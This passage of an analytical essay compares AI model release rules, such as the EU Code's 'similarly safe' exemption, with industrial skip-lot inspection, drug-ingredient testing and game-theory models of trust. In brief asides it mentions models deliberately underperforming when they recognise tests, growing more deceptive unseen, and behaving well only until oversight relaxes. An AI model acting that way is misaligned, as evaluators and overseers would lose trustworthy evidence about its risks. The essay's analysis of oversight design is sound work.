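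Since old evidence is worth so much less than new evidence, it makes sense to look for safe ways to collect more new evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on releasing self-driving cars in stages. Early stages limit how much harm the cars could do, and clean driving in each stage supports a stronger claim about the next.

### Successive AI models

When an AI developer releases a new model, its staff, procedures and test methods mostly stay the same, but the model's capabilities and behaviour change. Some parts of the developer's record therefore carry over more than others.

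A record of reporting test results accurately reflects the people and methods that produced it, so much of it should still apply to a new model. But the methods change. Anthropic reworded its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in April 2026 to produce version 3.1, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Even an unchanged test can become less effective, because a more capable model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. A test that found every dangerous ability in the last model could miss some in the next one, and nobody could tell this from the developer's earlier results.

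When a developer claims that a new model lacks some dangerous ability, it is usually wrong to start by assuming that the model is no worse than earlier ones. Developers build new models to be more capable, and a model that is better at finding security holes for a company's defenders is also better at finding them for an attacker. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests of Astra. Safe results from earlier models could not have replaced those tests.

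Claims about safeguards fall in between. Zhao and colleagues note that a self-driving car's separate safety system may keep its overall failure rate roughly constant even as the driving software changes, but that new software makes different mistakes, which the safety system may not catch. The same applies to a filter that blocked dangerous answers from an old model and must now block them from a new one.

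### The European rule on similar models

The European Union applies the "no worse" argument to AI models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these risks, lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer compares the models separately for each risk, so a model could qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

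For a model to serve as the reference, three things must be true:

- Either it has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report, or it was on the market before the Chapter came out.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

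The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially add to the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

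A developer whose model qualifies may omit the following:

| Usual duty | Condition for omitting it |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders as part of the full assessment | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| An updated report to the AI Office every six months, for the developer's most capable models | The model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified |
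| A published summary of the model report, where otherwise necessary | The model qualifies as similarly safe or safer |

So a developer may indeed skip external evaluation. It must still assess the model itself and explain to the AI Office why both models meet the conditions. (It may also go without an external evaluation if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.)

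The rule's main strength is that it excludes materially more capable models, so it suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model better than a new flagship. The benchmark comparison serves much the same purpose as the comparison of adverse driving scenarios. It gives a reason to believe the new model is no worse, although nobody has to say how strong that belief is. But the outcome is nearly all-or-nothing, because a model that qualifies can go from a required outside evaluation to none.

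The conditions also have gaps. A model marketed before the Chapter came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. The condition on behaviour covers only differences the developer knows of, and benchmarks of ability may not reveal that a model has become more likely to deceive its users. The text is also unclear on whether a model that skipped external evaluation can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of small increases in risk, each of which the developer was entitled to disregard, could add up to a large one.

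If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. Meanwhile, the newer model can stay on the market unless the developer has other reasons to withdraw it.

The Code requires a developer to complete a full assessment before releasing a change to a model already on sale if further training, new tools or more computing power materially undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply. This comes closer to weighing old evidence than the similar-model rule does, although the developer decides which parts still apply.

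### Who decides that a model is no worse

Under the Code, the developer judges its own model first. The AI Office normally receives the explanation by the time the model goes on sale, but it may come up to 15 business days later if the developer has sent an interim report and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The Office can then ask for more evidence, but customers may already be using the model. The similar-model rule may also spread into companies' own policies, because METR's template for such policies, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), has a section for it.

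Developers' own rules leave much of the judgement with the company too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to covered models the company has deployed externally and to some models in internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic assesses its models in Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyses the version before the April rewording, describes a commitment to outside review if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on "marginal risk", its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists, so relying on it is another form of the "no worse" argument, in which the comparison includes other companies' models.

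A developer that wants others to accept a high φ could build a track record for its "no worse" judgements. Each time it expected a new model to be no riskier than the last, it would record that prediction and then let outsiders test the model fully. It would need 29 correct predictions in a row to bring the 95% upper limit on its error rate below 10%, which is roughly what a φ of 0.9 requires. It would need more if the outside tests miss some mistakes or the models are too similar to count separately. A developer that skips external evaluation whenever the Code allows it will not build this record, because it omits the tests that could prove its predictions wrong.

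## Rules for moving between full, reduced and skipped inspection

A buyer who relaxes inspection case by case must decide after every bad result whether it was serious enough to matter, often while waiting for the goods. A switching rule sets in advance how many good results are needed for lighter inspection and which results end it. The best-known switching rules developed from a US military standard, MIL-STD 105, and are now part of ISO 2859-1, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

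### Judging a lot by a sample

The rules build on acceptance sampling, in which a buyer draws a random sample from each lot, counts the defective units, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on that count. The buyer first chooses an acceptance quality limit (AQL), roughly the highest average rate of defective units it will tolerate over a long series of lots. Tables in the standard give the sample size and the acceptance number, which is the largest number of defective units the sample may contain. IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for factory software, gives an example with an AQL of 0.65%, a sample of 125 units and an acceptance number of 2.

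The binomial distribution gives the chance that this plan accepts a large lot. The last two columns are for a stricter test, which allows at most one defective unit in the sample. This test matters for the switching rules.

| Defective units in the lot | Chance of acceptance | Chance of passing the stricter test | Chance of passing it ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 93% |
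| 0.65% (the AQL) | 95% | 80% | 11% |
| 0.9% | 90% | 69% | 2% |
| 2.1% | 51% | 26% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| 4.2% | 10% | 3% | Practically none |

*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the customary targets as a 5% risk of rejecting a good lot and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. This plan rejects 5% of lots at the AQL, but a lot's defect rate must be more than six times the AQL before its chance of acceptance falls to 10%. A single sample is therefore a weak check on a moderately bad lot, and a very weak one on a lot with one deadly unit in a thousand. The switching rules can help with moderately bad lots, because a supplier that keeps sending them will keep producing poor samples.

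### The switching rules of ISO 2859-1

Every supplier starts on normal inspection with a switching score of zero. As IFS sets out the rules of the 1999 edition, the score grows by 2 or 3 points with each good lot, depending on the plan:

- If the buyer takes one sample per lot and the acceptance number is 0 or 1, each accepted lot adds 2 points.
- If the acceptance number is 2 or more, a lot adds 3 points, but only if it would also have passed with the AQL one step tighter.
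- If the plan allows a second sample in doubtful cases, a lot adds 3 points if it passes on the first. If the plan allows up to five samples, it adds 3 points if it passes by the third.

Any other result resets the score to zero. A supplier needs 10 or 15 good lots in a row to reach a score of 30, which can qualify it for reduced inspection, with smaller samples. In the example with 125 units, one step tighter means an AQL of 0.40% and an acceptance number of 1. A lot with two defective units in its sample is therefore accepted, but it resets the score to zero. A supplier with 0.1% defective units will usually reach 30 on the first attempt. A supplier exactly at the original AQL will need about 40 lots on average, and one with 2.1% defective units has almost no chance of reaching 30.

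The score alone isn't enough. Production must be steady, and the responsible authority, meaning whoever manages the inspection system, must approve the change. The full set of switches is:

| Current inspection | Trigger | Next inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Score of at least 30, steady production and approval | Reduced |
| Reduced | One refused lot, irregular production or another good reason | Normal |
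| Normal | Two refused lots among five or fewer in a row | Tightened |
| Tightened | Five accepted lots in a row | Normal |
| Tightened | Five refused lots | Discontinued |
| Discontinued | Better quality, and approval | Tightened |

Tightened inspection applies a stricter standard to each lot, usually a lower acceptance number. Discontinuation means the buyer stops accepting lots based on samples until the supplier has improved. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the same thresholds.

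A supplier needs at least ten good lots to earn reduced inspection but loses it after one refusal. This protects the buyer and does little harm to a sound supplier that has been unlucky, which can earn reduced inspection back in ten or fifteen lots. Inspection moves from normal to tightened after two refusals close enough together, which takes longer when a supplier is only slightly bad. The move takes about four lots on average if each lot has a 50% chance of acceptance, and about 39 if each has a 90% chance.

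### What the 2026 edition added

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is the third edition of ISO 2859-1. It still provides for switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection and for discontinuing inspection, and its list of main changes includes no new thresholds for either. Buyers should still take the numbers from the new text, because Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026) mentions a revised table of switching rules. The edition is dated January 2026, but Vandenbemden, who sits on the standards committee of the American Society for Quality, wrote in April that editing errors still needed correcting before publication.

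The new edition mainly adds a path from normal or reduced inspection to skip-lot inspection, in which the buyer inspects only a randomly chosen fraction of lots and accepts the others unchecked. Both the producer and the product must qualify first. The edition also includes procedures for choosing lots at random and a rule for returning to normal inspection.

ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. If there are two producers or two processes, the buyer must apply the rules to each separately. Otherwise, the switching score is meaningless. Ten good lots from one factory do not qualify a second factory owned by the same company, and a distributor that buys from whichever producer is cheapest each month can't build up a score. An AI developer's successive models don't form such a series either. Its routine records might come closer,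 and the 1999 edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* lists "data or records" among the things a buyer can inspect this way.

### Qualifying for skipped inspection

The ISO series has a separate part on skip-lot inspection. To qualify under ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), a supplier must inspect every lot itself, record the results, and have a system that can detect and correct shifts in quality. The supplier must also not have undergone any change that might harm quality. The buyer or an independent inspector then reassesses the supplier at agreed intervals.

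The product must meet these conditions:

- Its design is stable.
- It has no class of fault that counts as critical, which in inspectors' usage means a fault likely to injure someone.
- The AQL is at least 0.025%, or one defective unit in 4,000.
- The supplier has produced it more or less continuously, and at the AQL or better, for an agreed period. The default for both is six months, with at least one lot a month.
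- It has not been on tightened inspection during the qualification period.
- At least the last ten lots passed the first time they were offered, and the product has scored 50 points within 20 lots.

A supplier earns points towards a separate qualification score, up to 5 per lot on normal inspection and up to 3 on reduced inspection. It therefore needs at least 10 lots on normal inspection or 17 on reduced to qualify. A certificate for the supplier's general quality system, such as ISO 9001, does not replace the assessment of the product.

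These rules are for products whose faults cost money or annoy customers. The 2005 rules don't allow skipping inspection for faults that could kill, however good the supplier's record, and that restriction matters most here.

Once a product qualifies, the buyer inspects each lot with a probability between one in two and one in five. If an inspected lot fails, or passes so narrowly that the product's score resets to zero, the buyer suspends skipping and inspects every lot. According to IFS, the product can return to skipping, with more frequent inspection than before, if it earns 18 points with four to six acceptances in a row. Otherwise it loses its qualification.

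### The long-run average

Skip-lot inspection is older than these standards. Perry (1990), in *Skip-Lot Sampling*, traces it to the American engineer Harold Dodge in 1955. Dodge's plans differ from the ISO rules, but the best known, SkSP-2, is simple enough to analyse exactly. Under SkSP-2, the buyer inspects every lot until *i* lots in a row have passed. The buyer then inspects each lot with probability *f* until one fails, and then goes back to inspecting every lot.

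Let *P* be the probability that a lot passes when the buyer inspects it. Full inspection then lasts (1 − *P*^*i*) ÷ [(1 − *P*)*P*^*i*] lots on average, which is the usual waiting time for *i* successes in a row. Skipping lasts 1 ÷ [*f*(1 − *P*)] lots, because each lot has a probability *f* of inspection and, if inspected, a probability 1 − *P* of refusal. Weighting the acceptance rate in each phase by the length of the phase gives the long-run share of lots that the buyer accepts:

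*[fP + (1 − f)P^i] ÷ [f + (1 − f)P^i]*

Here are the results if the buyer starts skipping after eight good lots and then inspects one lot in four:

| Chance that an inspected lot passes | Average length of full inspection | Average length of skipping | Share of all lots inspected | Share of all lots accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8 lots | 400 lots | 27% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 13 lots | 40 lots | 44% | 95.6% |
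| 0.5 | 510 lots | 8 lots | 99% | 50.6% |

Skipping seems to do almost no harm with the bad supplier in the last row. The buyer accepts 51% of its lots, against the 50% it would accept if it inspected every one. A supplier this bad hardly ever gets eight acceptances in a row, so it spends nearly all its time under full inspection. The mediocre supplier in the middle row is more worrying, because it qualifies easily for skipping and the share of its lots that the buyer refuses falls from 10% to 4.4%.

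### The delay after a supplier turns bad

The formula assumes that *P* never changes, so it describes a supplier that has always been bad. The buyer should worry more about a supplier that was good, qualified for skipping and then got worse. That supplier is already in the skipping phase when its quality drops. If its lots now have a 50% chance of passing inspection, it delivers an average of 1 ÷ (0.25 × 0.5) = 8 lots up to and including the first refusal, compared with 2 under full inspection. If the chance is 90%, the figures are 40 and 10.

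In the 50% case, the buyer accepts an average of seven bad lots instead of one before the first refusal. It has tested only one of the seven, and that one passed. About one time in 20, the buyer accepts more than 22 bad lots before the first refusal.

The delay in refusing a supplier's lots after it turns bad depends only on the fraction of lots inspected and the detection power of the check, *d*. Requiring 80 good lots in a row instead of eight would keep out more mediocre suppliers, but a supplier that turned bad after qualifying would still deliver eight lots on average before the first refusal. If the buyer can tolerate an average of *D* bad lots, including the one it refuses, it must inspect at least 1 ÷ (*dD*) of the lots. For an average of five bad lots, this is 22% with a detection power of 0.9 and 40% with 0.5. With a detection power of 0.1, the formula gives 200%, so even inspecting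 every lot would be too slow and the buyer needs a better test.

Liebesman, an American quality engineer, treated this delay as one of three quantities to control in a proposed US standard, along with the time a supplier needs to qualify and the chance that it resumes skipping after an interruption. The ISO rules shorten the delay by interrupting skipping after narrow passes as well as refusals. In the example with 125 units, a sample with two defective units is acceptable but still interrupts skipping. If one lot in four is inspected, a supplier that slips to 2.1% defective units delivers an average of about five lots before an interruption, compared with eight if only refusals counted. For a supplier that slips to 0.9%, the average is about 13 lots instead of nearly 40. The stricter rule also causes more false alarms, since about one in five inspected lots from a supplier exactly at the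 AQL would trigger an interruption.

Some plans let a supplier's good record delay the return to full inspection. *A New System of Skip-Lot Sampling Plans including Resampling* describes a plan in which, if a lot is refused but enough of the preceding samples passed, the buyer inspects the next lot and continues skipping if it passes. That lot may get several attempts. A bad lot with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would pass within two attempts three times out of four. The buyer would then keep skipping lots even though the supplier's record no longer reflected its current quality.

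Choosing lots at random has a drawback too, because it takes longer on average to catch a supplier that turns bad by accident. If a test never misses a bad lot and the supplier turns bad at a random moment, a fixed schedule of inspecting every fourth lot catches the problem within four lots, and after 2.5 on average. Inspecting each lot with a probability of one in four takes four lots on average and has no upper limit. But a supplier that knows the fixed schedule can keep sending three poor lots and one good one without being caught. Picking one lot at random from each block of four limits the delay to seven lots, though once the supplier sees an inspection, it knows that the rest of the block won't be inspected. A fixed schedule is therefore better for catching accidental problems, unless the supplier might exploit the schedule, in which case random choice is better.

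### When past lots don't predict the next

Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, tested skipping in simulations for the US Army, which requires a test sample from every lot of ammunition. They modelled several patterns of quality. These are their results for SkSP-2 with six good lots to qualify and one lot in ten inspected afterwards:

| Pattern of quality | Reduction in testing | Bad lots accepted when testing every lot | Bad lots accepted with skipping |
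|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and good | 87% | No bad lots | No bad lots |
| Drifting over time, with some random variation | 37% | 16% | 20% |
| Good on average, but erratic | 70% | 30% | 80% |

Skipping lots works fairly well when a supplier's quality drifts, because a supplier that has become bad tends to stay bad for a while. After refusing a lot, the buyer inspects every lot until quality recovers. The rule fails when quality is erratic, because six good lots in a row are then little evidence that the seventh will be good. The 2005 ISO rules address this by requiring a reason to believe that the skipped lots are like the inspected ones.

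Boarnet and Powell also tried their own rule, in which the chance of skipping depends on how confident the buyer is about current quality. The buyer keeps a running count of units that passed and failed, and multiplies both totals by 0.8 each time another lot arrives, which is a practical way to give older results less weight. In their example, the totals after two tested lots are 81.8 passes and 9.8 failures. After two skipped lots, they are 52.35 and 6.27. The estimated failure rate is still about 11%, but less evidence supports it, so the chance of testing the next lot rises.

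With a low tolerance for risk, Boarnet and Powell's rule saved 23% of the testing when quality drifted, and raised the share of bad lots accepted only from 16.2% to 16.7%. It worked poorly when quality was erratic, accepting 71% of bad lots with the same setting and 85% with a more tolerant one. They conclude that nobody should use any kind of skip-lot testing if accepting more bad lots could seriously harm the end user, who in their case is a soldier.

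### The American rule for drug ingredients

The US rule that lets drug makers rely on suppliers' certificates takes a different approach. Under paragraph (d)(2) of eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures* (title 21, section 211.84), the drug maker must still carry out "at least one specific identity test" on the ingredient and must confirm the supplier's reliability through "appropriate validation of the supplier's test results at appropriate intervals".

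The regulation has no equivalent of the score of 30. Each drug maker decides how many confirmed results make a supplier reliable and how often to confirm them again. The maker must reject a lot that fails, but section 211.84 does not specify how much extra testing the supplier's later lots should get. A parallel rule for dietary supplements is a little more specific about the evidence. According to the eCFR, a certificate must describe the test methods and give the limits and actual results, and the manufacturer must confirm the supplier's results before relying on the certificate.

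The identity test protects patients when a supplier's certificate is false. The Haitian syrup makers who trusted their sellers' certificates did not carry out full identity testing, which would have measured the diethylene glycol. FDA found the same two failings behind an outbreak in Panama in October 2006. The American regulation did not cover these local manufacturers, but they had omitted the only test that it requires drug makers to perform in every case.

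FDA's *Guidance for Industry on Testing of Glycerin for Diethylene Glycol* (2007) recommended that drug makers test every lot of glycerin for diethylene glycol as part of identity testing. By 2023 the law required this test because it was part of the official identity test.

In 2023, FDA went further and recommended testing every container in every lot of glycerin and similar ingredients. Drug makers may normally consider a supplier's "past quality history" when deciding how many containers to sample, but FDA had seen contamination vary widely between containers in the same lot. If 5 of the 20 drums in a lot are contaminated, testing one drum finds the problem 25% of the time and testing three finds it 60% of the time, however good the supplier's history is.

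Some companies still omit the test. *Series of FDA Warning Letters due to inadequate Testing of Glycerin* describes a letter to a hand sanitizer maker that had not adequately tested each shipment of its high-risk ingredients. Warning letters about the testing of starting materials have become much more frequent since 2023, according to *Testing for ethylene glycol, diethylene glycol and methanol*, though this may reflect closer FDA scrutiny as well as worse practice.

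### Four parts of a sound rule

The 2005 ISO rules and the drug regulation are strong in different places.

| Part of the rule | ISO skip-lot inspection | US drug ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Entry threshold | At least ten accepted lots and 50 points, plus assessments of supplier and product | Validated supplier results, with no set number |
| Choice of what to check | Lots picked at random | Left mostly to the drug maker |
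| Check that the buyer never waives | None on skipped lots, though the supplier must inspect every lot itself | Identity test |
| Return to fuller inspection | Automatic after a refusal or a narrow pass | No set trigger |

The entry threshold keeps out suppliers whose record is short or mediocre. Choosing lots at random keeps a supplier from knowing which ones to prepare for inspection, which matters more if the supplier would gain by lowering its standards. The buyer never waives the check for faults that are too dangerous to find late. Automatic return to fuller inspection limits the damage when a supplier gets worse, and it takes the decision away from people who may not want to believe that a trusted supplier has slipped. It works only if some checking continues, because an exemption from inspection, like the one China once gave trusted dairy companies, produces no inspection results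 that could trigger the return.

The cough-syrup company could combine all four. It runs every test on every lot until at least ten in a row have passed, over six months or more. After that, it runs the identity test, including the measurement of diethylene glycol, on every drum of every lot, and the remaining purity tests on one lot in four. It picks those lots at random after they arrive, so the seller can't know which ones to prepare. After one failed test, the company goes back to full testing of every lot. It also keeps samples from the lots it skipped, because returning to full testing doesn't check glycerin it has already accepted. If the seller changes its factory or process, the company restarts the count of passed lots from zero.

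If the purity tests catch 90% of substandard lots, a seller that starts sending only substandard lots will deliver an average of 4.4, including the first one refused. The company will have accepted three or four of them on average, so it should use this rule only for impurities that would not be dangerous in that many lots.

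## Why a trusted supplier stays honest, or stops

The formulas for skipping lots assume that the chance of a bad lot doesn't depend on whether anyone plans to inspect it. But a glycerin seller can choose how careful to be. Care costs money, and the seller may well notice when a customer stops testing every shipment. Its good record shows how it behaved while the customer was checking, and it may behave differently afterwards. Economists and game theorists have studied when a trusted supplier keeps up its quality, and their models give some idea of how much checking has to continue.

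### A cheat that waits for trust

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring, so the less a buyer checks a supplier, the more it trusts it. The paper extends a model that *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) applied to a narrower range of situations. Two players meet for many rounds, and each player cooperates or cheats in each round. A trusting player starts by checking every round, and cheats back if the other player cheated in the previous round. Once the other player's good rounds outnumber its bad ones by a set number, *θ*, the trusting player cooperates automatically and checks each round only with probability *p*. If a check finds cheating, the trusting player permanently returns to checking every round.

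The researchers also designed an opponent to exploit this rule. It cooperates until the other player trusts it, then cheats in every round. A glycerin seller with this strategy would ship pure glycerin until the syrup company stopped testing each lot, then switch to a cheaper source.

Suppose the two do business for 50 rounds and trust takes three good rounds. An honest supplier earns 1 a round, or 50 in total. A cheating supplier earns *T* a round until a check catches it, and nothing after that. Leaving out the cost of checking, the cheat's average total is:

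*3 + T × [1 − (1 − p)^47] ÷ p*

The cheat earns the 3 before it starts cheating. The rest of its earnings is *T* times the average number of rounds in which it can cheat, including the round in which a check catches it.

| Profit per round of cheating (*T*) | Chance of a check once trusted (*p*) | Cheat's total | Honest supplier's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11 | 50 |
| 2 | 2% | 64 | 50 |
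| 10 | 25% | 43 | 50 |
| 10 | 2% | 310 | 50 |

Honesty pays better once *p* exceeds about 3.4% if *T* is 2, or about 21% if *T* is 10. (Perret and colleagues don't consider values of *T* above 2, so the last two rows go beyond the games they studied.)

A longer trial would not deter this supplier from cheating afterward, because it earns the honest profit during the trial anyway. If the trial lasted 30 rounds instead of three, the buyer would have to check about 8% of the later rounds instead of 3.4%, because the supplier would have less business left to lose by cheating.

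A rate of checking that deters cheating can still be too low for safety. Checking 5% of rounds is enough to deter cheating when *T* is 2. But the threat of a check doesn't prevent accidents, and a supplier whose quality fell by accident would send 20 bad shipments on average before a check found the problem.

Han and colleagues assume that a check always finds the truth. With a weaker test, deterrence depends on *p* multiplied by the test's detection power, the share of cheating it catches. A test that catches half of all cheating doubles the required rate of checking to about 7% when *T* is 2. When *T* is 10, a test that catches only 10% of cheating can't deter the cheat even if the buyer runs it every round, because deterrence requires catching 21%.

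Perret and colleagues also calculated how the strategies would spread through a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. The possible strategies were the trusting one, one that waits to be trusted and then cheats, always cooperating, always cheating, and checking every round. Each check reduced a player's earnings. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating pays better in any single round, the trusting strategy was the most common when this reduction was moderate. Adding it and the strategy that exploits it increased cooperation at every size of reduction tested, although players who always cheat became the largest group when the reduction was large. Trust made little difference in games where cheating was less tempting. Han and colleagues had found that the trusting strategy did best in long relationships of intermediate importance.

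Trusting players also did well when players sometimes cheated by mistake. A player who checks every round retaliates for every mistake, which can set off many rounds of retaliation. A trusting player doesn't retaliate for mistakes in rounds it doesn't check. Lowering *p* from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in the games with less temptation to cheat, but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma.

These results are about the two players' own payoffs, and nobody else appears in the model. An overlooked mistake helps in this setting because it keeps the relationship going, but if the mistake is a drum of contaminated glycerin, somebody drinks it. The players also can't rebuild lost trust, and the researchers set *θ* and *p* themselves instead of letting the players adjust them. So the calculations show that checking less can survive as a habit among self-interested traders, including in the presence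 of cheats. They don't show that a particular buyer is safe in adopting it. (Perret and colleagues compare their cheat to an AI system that behaves well only until its developer or auditor relaxes oversight.)

### How buyers learn about quality

In the 50-round game, only the buyer's own check can expose a cheat. Most suppliers also have other customers, and customers share what they learn. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009) show in *Reputation for Quality* that the effect of this information depends on whether customers hear about successes or failures.

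In one model, a firm sells to customers who can't see quality and pay according to how likely they think it is to be high. That belief is the firm's reputation. Quality stays the same until something disturbs it, such as a change of technology, and is then high only if the firm was investing in it at the time. The firm therefore invests when having high quality would add enough to its future income to justify the investment.

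When customers learn only from successes that prove high quality, such as a biotechnology company's successful drug trial, each success raises the firm's reputation to the maximum. This helps an unknown firm a great deal but adds almost nothing for a firm that everyone already admires, so the incentive to invest falls as reputation rises. Firms invest until their reputation reaches a certain level, stop while it declines, and then start again.

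Now suppose that customers learn only from failures that prove low quality, as when a computer's battery explodes. One failure reduces the firm's reputation to zero. A firm with an excellent reputation has the most to lose, so it has the strongest incentive to invest, while a firm with a poor reputation may stop investing. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point to a study of eBay sellers that fits this pattern. After one negative review, a seller became more likely to receive others and to leave the site.

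Customers mostly learn about safety from failures, because a safe batch of glycerin doesn't make the news. A trusted supplier of a dangerous product should therefore have the strongest reason to be careful. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to check it less, but only if customers find out about its failures.

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model gives a condition for how often that must happen. A firm with a perfect reputation keeps investing only if:

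*λμ(1 − c) ÷ [r(r + λ + μ)] > c*

Here *μ* is the number of public failures per year that a low-quality firm can expect, *c* is the cost of care as a share of the income that a perfect reputation brings, *λ* is the number of disturbances to quality per year, and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future income. If a disturbance comes every two years on average, a low-quality firm must have public failures at least this often:

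| Cost of care | Patient firm (discounts the future by 10% a year) | Impatient firm (30% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of income | Once in 32 years | Once in 7 years |
| 50% of income | Once in 7 years | Once in 10 months |

Suppose a careless glycerin seller would harm someone once a year, and taking care costs half its income. A patient seller will stay careful only if at least 15% of these cases would become public. An impatient one would be careless even if every case became public. These figures are optimistic, because the model assumes that a single public failure ends the firm's income for ever.

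Real failures often aren't traced to the supplier responsible. If the certificate doesn't name the glycerin's manufacturer, as in some of the diethylene glycol poisonings, the manufacturer can ship poison and keep its reputation. Customers' own tests are also one of the main ways a bad lot is discovered before it hurts anyone. A buyer that tests less therefore lowers *μ*, and with it the supplier's reason to be careful. If all the customers test less at once, each relying on the others' tests to keep the supplier careful, the supplier may have little fear of being caught.

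Reputation also keeps a supplier careful only if customers can't easily dismiss a failure as bad luck. Suppose an accident is five times as likely with a careless supplier as with a careful one. Customers who were 50% sure that the supplier was careful drop to 17% after an accident, but customers who were 99% sure drop only to 95%. The second group blames bad luck, which is reasonable given the evidence they have. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when customers can't draw firm conclusions from any single event, and care is fairly cheap, firms with the highest reputations can stop taking care even if customers only get bad news. A proper investigation of each accident can establish whether the supplier was at fault, so that a good reputation no longer protects a careless one.

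### Random inspections or fixed dates

A buyer with a limited budget for checks must also decide when to make them. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model the same kind of firm as Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, but let a regulator inspect it at a cost and publish the result. They look for the inspection policy that is best for the regulator while giving the firm a reason to be fully careful at all times.

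When inspection dates are fixed, a firm has the least incentive to comply just after an inspection. A lapse then may correct itself before the next visit, and any penalty is a long way off. The regulator has to inspect often enough to deter lapses even then, so the firm has more incentive than it needs for the rest of the interval. Random inspections at a constant rate avoid this excess incentive because the expected wait for the next inspection is always the same.

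The saving is easy to calculate for a firm that spends half its top income on care, discounts the future by 10% a year, and has its quality disturbed every two years on average. The regulator needs the expected value of *e*^(−0.6 × years to the next inspection) to be at least 0.6 at every moment. These policies just achieve that:

| Policy | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 10 months |
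| No inspection for six months, then 52% of firms at once and the others at random | 12 months |
| Random from the start | 13 months |

Random timing needs about a quarter fewer inspections than fixed dates. If quality changed ten times as fast, the regulator would have to inspect at random times about every two months on average, because a lapse would seldom last until a later visit. A record of infrequent inspections is therefore more useful for a slow-changing process than for one the supplier can fix quickly.

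Fixed dates have an advantage if the regulator also wants to know the firm's quality for its own sake, for example to prevent a disaster or steer customers to better firms. The regulator already knows the quality right after an inspection, so it should wait until it has become uncertain before inspecting again. Varas and colleagues prove that when both purposes matter, the best policy can take the mixed form in the table, with no inspections for a period after each visit and random visits after that. If the firm hardly needs an incentive, perhaps because it cares about quality itself, fixed dates alone are best. Their example of scheduled inspection is American aircraft, which have some checks due every 400 to 600 flight hours. Their example of random inspection is restaurant kitchens, which can be cleaned quickly before an announced visit.

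The advantage of random timing is smaller when cheating leaves permanent evidence. If a seller's purchase records will always show that it bought industrial glycerin, an auditor who reads them once a year will catch the seller whichever month it cheated.

Even then, random inspections have an advantage if carelessness leads to accidents that would put the supplier out of business. Suppose a careless supplier has one such accident a year on average. If an inspection is scheduled for a year from now, the supplier has only a 37% chance of still being in business by then, so it can largely disregard the inspection. Random inspections that also average one a year have a 50% chance of reaching it before the accident, because some come early. For a supplier whose main task is to prevent breakdowns, the same number of inspections is therefore a stronger deterrent if the dates are random.

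All this assumes that the inspector will stick to its plan. In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, Achim and Knoepfle (2025) study a buyer that can't promise anything in advance. At each moment the buyer decides whether to keep approving the supplier and whether to pay for an inspection, and it inspects only if it wants to know the answer. Just after a good inspection it already knows the answer, so it doesn't inspect again. The supplier expects this and makes no effort, and Achim and Knoepfle call this period "blind trust". Because the buyer realizes that the supplier has stopped making an effort, its trust gradually declines until inspecting seems worthwhile again. It then inspects at random, and the supplier makes some effort but less than it could.

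When trust is high, the supplier's effort substitutes for the buyer's oversight. The harder the buyer thinks the supplier has been working, the less reason it has to inspect, and the less it inspects, the less reason the supplier has to work, so full effort can't last. When trust is low, the supplier's effort makes the buyer more willing to inspect, because an inspection might bring good news. The relationship may then recover, with the supplier making full effort until an inspection confirms that effort, or the relationship may end.

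Achim and Knoepfle find that making inspections cheaper can lead the buyer to inspect so much that the relationship loses its value to the supplier, which then stops trying. I would not rely heavily on this result for safety checks, because the buyer in their model can only give or withhold approval and can't fine or reward anyone.

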